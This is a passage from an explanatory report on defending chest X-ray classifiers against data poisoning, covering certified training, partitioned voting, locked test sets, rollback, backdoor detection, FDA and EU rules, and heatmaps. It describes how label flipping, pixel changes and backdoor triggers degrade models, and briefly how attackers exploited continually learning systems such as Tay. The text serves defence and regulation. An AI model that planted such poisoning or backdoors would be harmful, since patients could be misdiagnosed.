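Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, combine robust averaging with a filter for unusual updates and a shared log. The log is a blockchain, a record that participants can add to but can't easily rewrite. It stores a hash of each update and a trust score for each hospital, so investigators can establish who sent each update. They report that filtering and robust averaging together substantially reduced the harm from five kinds of poisoning. But they tested small networks on tables of breast cancer measurements,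 so the result may not hold for large networks trained on X-rays. The log only helps to assign responsibility, because a poisoned update has a valid hash like any other.

### A guaranteed limit on the damage

Adversarial training and friendly noise are also used during training, mainly to counter small pixel changes. Neither guarantees a limit on the damage an unknown attack could do. Certified training does so by calculating the most damage any attack of a given size could do.

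Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a range for every weight instead of a single value. The range covers every value the weight could have reached if an attacker had altered up to n examples in each training batch. At first the highest and lowest values are the same. After each step, they become:

new lowest = old lowest − η × highest possible average slope

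new highest = old highest − η × lowest possible average slope

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose a weight is 1.00, η is 0.1, and the average slope over a batch of 100 films is 0.2. Ordinary training changes the weight to 0.98. Suppose also that an attacker can flip ten labels, and each flip can change that film's slope by up to 1 in either direction. The average slope could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, so the new weight lies between 0.97 and 0.99. In the next step, the method has to cover every weight in that range and another ten flips, so the range widens.

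After training, the method calculates the lowest and highest scores that each test image could get. Suppose a film's score is 2 × weight − 1.90. With the weight range above, the score lies between 0.04 and 0.08, which is always positive, so no permitted attack could have changed the classification. If the score were 2 × weight − 1.96, it would lie between −0.02 and 0.02. It could then be positive or negative, so the method could not guarantee the classification. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly.

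Sosnin and colleagues tested this on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans. They first trained a small network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out scans that show drusen (deposits under the retina). They then trained its final layers further with 6,000 scans per batch, half of them showing drusen, and assumed that an attacker might have tampered with the drusen scans.

The extra training was guaranteed to improve the network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, were false. At that point, certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before the extra training. The guarantee against altered pixels was weaker. Changing about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02, or roughly five grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, removed the guaranteed benefit.

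These guarantees are pessimistic because the calculation assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. When Sosnin and colleagues randomly mislabelled drusen scans as healthy, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the certified limit. The method could guarantee little against backdoors. Even without poisoned training data, a perturbation of 0.009 at test time reduced the certified accuracy below 50%.

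Each training step on the eye scans took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10, although the slowdown was smaller on the other datasets. The ranges also widen as networks get deeper, and useful guarantees often require unusually large batches or short training. The network in the eye experiment had two convolutional layers, far fewer than a DenseNet-121, so the method still seems far from giving a useful guarantee for a typical chest X-ray classifier.

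Another certified method, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A false label can affect only one model, and therefore only one vote. If 38 of 50 models vote "abnormal", an attacker needs at least 13 false labels to prevent an "abnormal" majority. On handwritten digits, the method gave guarantees at least as strong as those of Sosnin's method in every test, but it used 3,000 models. It is also poorly suited to small medical collections, because splitting Lee's 2,509 films among 50 models would give each only about 50 films.

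### A test the attacker can't reach

The most useful check on a finished classifier is a locked test set, a set of independently labelled films that neither the developers nor anyone who supplies training data can see or change. It can catch availability attacks and, if the hospital reports results for each disease separately, many kinds of label flipping. It misses backdoors unless the test films happen to contain the trigger. Most of the work is in having experts read the films, especially for rare diseases.

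Even if the test films are kept secret, test scores can become misleading when developers see them repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software, describes experiments on this problem in *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*. Researchers repeatedly changed a model and tested it on the same small dataset. The measured AUC rose well above the true one because the models had gradually adapted to the test.

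Selection alone can produce part of this effect. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a classifier, and chance moves their test scores by a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. That could hide a real loss of nearly two points from poisoning. Thresholdout reduces the problem by adding random noise to the reported results and revealing the test score only when it differs enough from the training score. This makes results more accurate on average, but makes each one less certain.

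A hospital needs to keep old versions of the classifier to detect gradual damage, and it can also restore one if a new version fails. To restore a version, the hospital needs its software, image-processing settings and decision thresholds as well as its weights.

Restoring an earlier version is much faster than retraining, but the hospital needs to know which version is clean. If poisoning goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate, a hospital that updates its classifier every month may have to go back as many as 12 versions. The old version may also work less well with a new scanner. Restoring it doesn't help patients whom the poisoned version has already misdiagnosed, so staff would still have to find and reread those patients' X-rays.

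A hospital can make poisoning through updates harder by holding every new version of the classifier until it has passed the locked test. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, none of them medical, involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. In each, attackers relied on the system continuing to learn after its release.

An ordinary test can't rule out a backdoor, so developers can also search the finished model for one. Trigger reconstruction looks for a small pattern that makes the classifier give the same answer on many films. If a tiny patch can do this for one disease but not for others, the classifier may contain a backdoor. The method doesn't require a film that contains the trigger, but it generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern, so it may miss a warp or another trigger that changes from film to film.

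Another approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones, which can require thousands of example models. *Explaining poisoned AI models* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2025) compares how clean and poisoned networks use their internal computing units. This is also an explanation method, but it describes the whole network instead of colouring the parts of one image.

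### What the rules require

Under US rules, manufacturers choose most of these checks. A manufacturer can ask FDA to approve a plan for future updates along with the classifier, so that it doesn't have to apply again for each update. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the updates, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

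In an earlier version of this guidance, which had the same three parts, FDA recommended comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version. It also recommended keeping test data separate from development, checking high-risk groups of patients, and not releasing an update that fails its tests for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve. One example question in that version is about what controls would prevent "malicious addition or deletion of data". Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the current version, lists criteria for returning a device to an earlier version among the update procedures.

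The guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force, and FDA can act against a manufacturer that departs from it. The protection therefore depends heavily on what the manufacturer has promised. If a plan sets no limit on missed cases of a particular disease, an update could follow the plan and still make the classifier much worse at recognising that disease.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers the security of the whole device and recommends controls including authentication, data integrity, logging, recovery and software updates. These could keep an outsider away from the training data or help identify an insider who tampers with it, but they can't establish whether a label is medically correct. The guidance is nonbinding. Federal law separately requires makers of "cyber devices" (broadly, those that contain software and can connect to the internet) to provide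 a list of software components, but this list wouldn't normally include the training images.

The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pretrained components. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to address the risk that biased outputs will influence later training. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date should apply to chest X-ray classifiers that need outside approval as medical devices.

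Abtahi and colleagues argue that the AI Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing. This is fair in that Article 15 covers poisoning but doesn't prescribe a test or specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance, so it doesn't fill the gap.

Explanation methods have only a small role in these documents. FDA doesn't ask for heatmaps in its example questions on data, retraining and performance, or include explanation methods in its categories of cybersecurity controls. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but this requirement, in Article 13, is separate from the rules on poisoning. NIST lists NeuronInspect, which looks for unusual heatmaps, among methods for detecting backdoors. NIST also describes how attackers used explanation methods to find which features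 matter and design small triggers for malware detectors.

### A layered defence, mostly untested

Abtahi and colleagues propose combining many of these measures in four layers: monitoring, active defence, governance and safer design. For a poisoned X-ray classifier, they recommend starting with input validation and spectral signatures, then checking for disagreement between models. For federated learning, their main defence is robust averaging, although they call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Using several layers is a sensible response to that weakness, but they didn't test the layers together.

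Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence with several parts. Other researchers have tested some of these, including activation filters, robust averaging and adversarial training. The most distinctive part, MEDLEY, remains a proposal for detecting poisoning. It would run the current classifier alongside its two previous versions and models from other vendors, and radiologists would investigate if disagreement between the models rose for a particular group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues label every proposed configuration unvalidated, and they haven't measured the computing power required or the number of false alarms.

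False alarms could be common. Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of films, and a hospital sees 50 films a month from each of 20 patient groups. The hospital investigates any group with at least six disagreements in a month, three times the usual number. Even without poisoning, at least one group would reach six disagreements in about a quarter of months.

Slow poisoning could also escape the comparison between versions. If each update causes errors on another 1% of films, the current version differs from the one two updates earlier on only about 2% more films, which could be hard to distinguish from normal disagreement. Including the original version in the comparison would make the difference larger. Models from other vendors offer better protection if they were trained on different data, but several vendors may have started from the same poisoned public network.

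A proposed safer design restricts what a model can output so that a poisoned answer is easier to notice. As an example, Abtahi and colleagues cite software that analyses smiles by locating 13 points on the face and calculating measurements from them. Impossible positions would reveal an error, but the example does not show that the design resists poisoning. On a chest X-ray, a program could outline the heart and chest and divide the heart's width by the chest's. A ratio above 0.5 usually counts as an enlarged heart. A radiologist could check the outlines directly, but a small error can change the result. If a heart is 15.6 cm wide in a 30 cm chest, an outline 0.9 cm too narrow lowers the ratio from 0.52 to 0.49, and the heart no longer counts as enlarged.

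### Where heatmaps fit

Heatmaps add the most to the search for backdoors, because clean test films can't reveal a trigger. They are most useful after another check has found a suspicious group of films. For example, an activation filter might separate 60 films from the rest of those labelled "pneumonia". If their heatmaps all highlight the same mark in the corner, the group may contain a trigger. If they highlight the lungs, the group might instead be an unusual form of the disease, although a trigger that covers the whole film could produce the same result.

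Starting with a suspicious group also lowers the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example of a combined heatmap check, only about one alarm in 56 was correct. If half the films in the group contained a trigger, about 95% of alarms would be correct at the same invented detection rates. Those rates may not hold for films that a filter has selected.

When poisoning alters pixels without adding a trigger, file hashes and a locked test set are better first checks than heatmaps. Heatmaps may then help show whether the classifier has started using a different part of the film, if the change is larger than the usual variation between clean models.

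Heatmaps help least against label flipping because they can still look normal when labels have been flipped. If a hospital suspects false labels and has only a few hours of a radiologist's time, rereading films is more useful than inspecting heatmaps.
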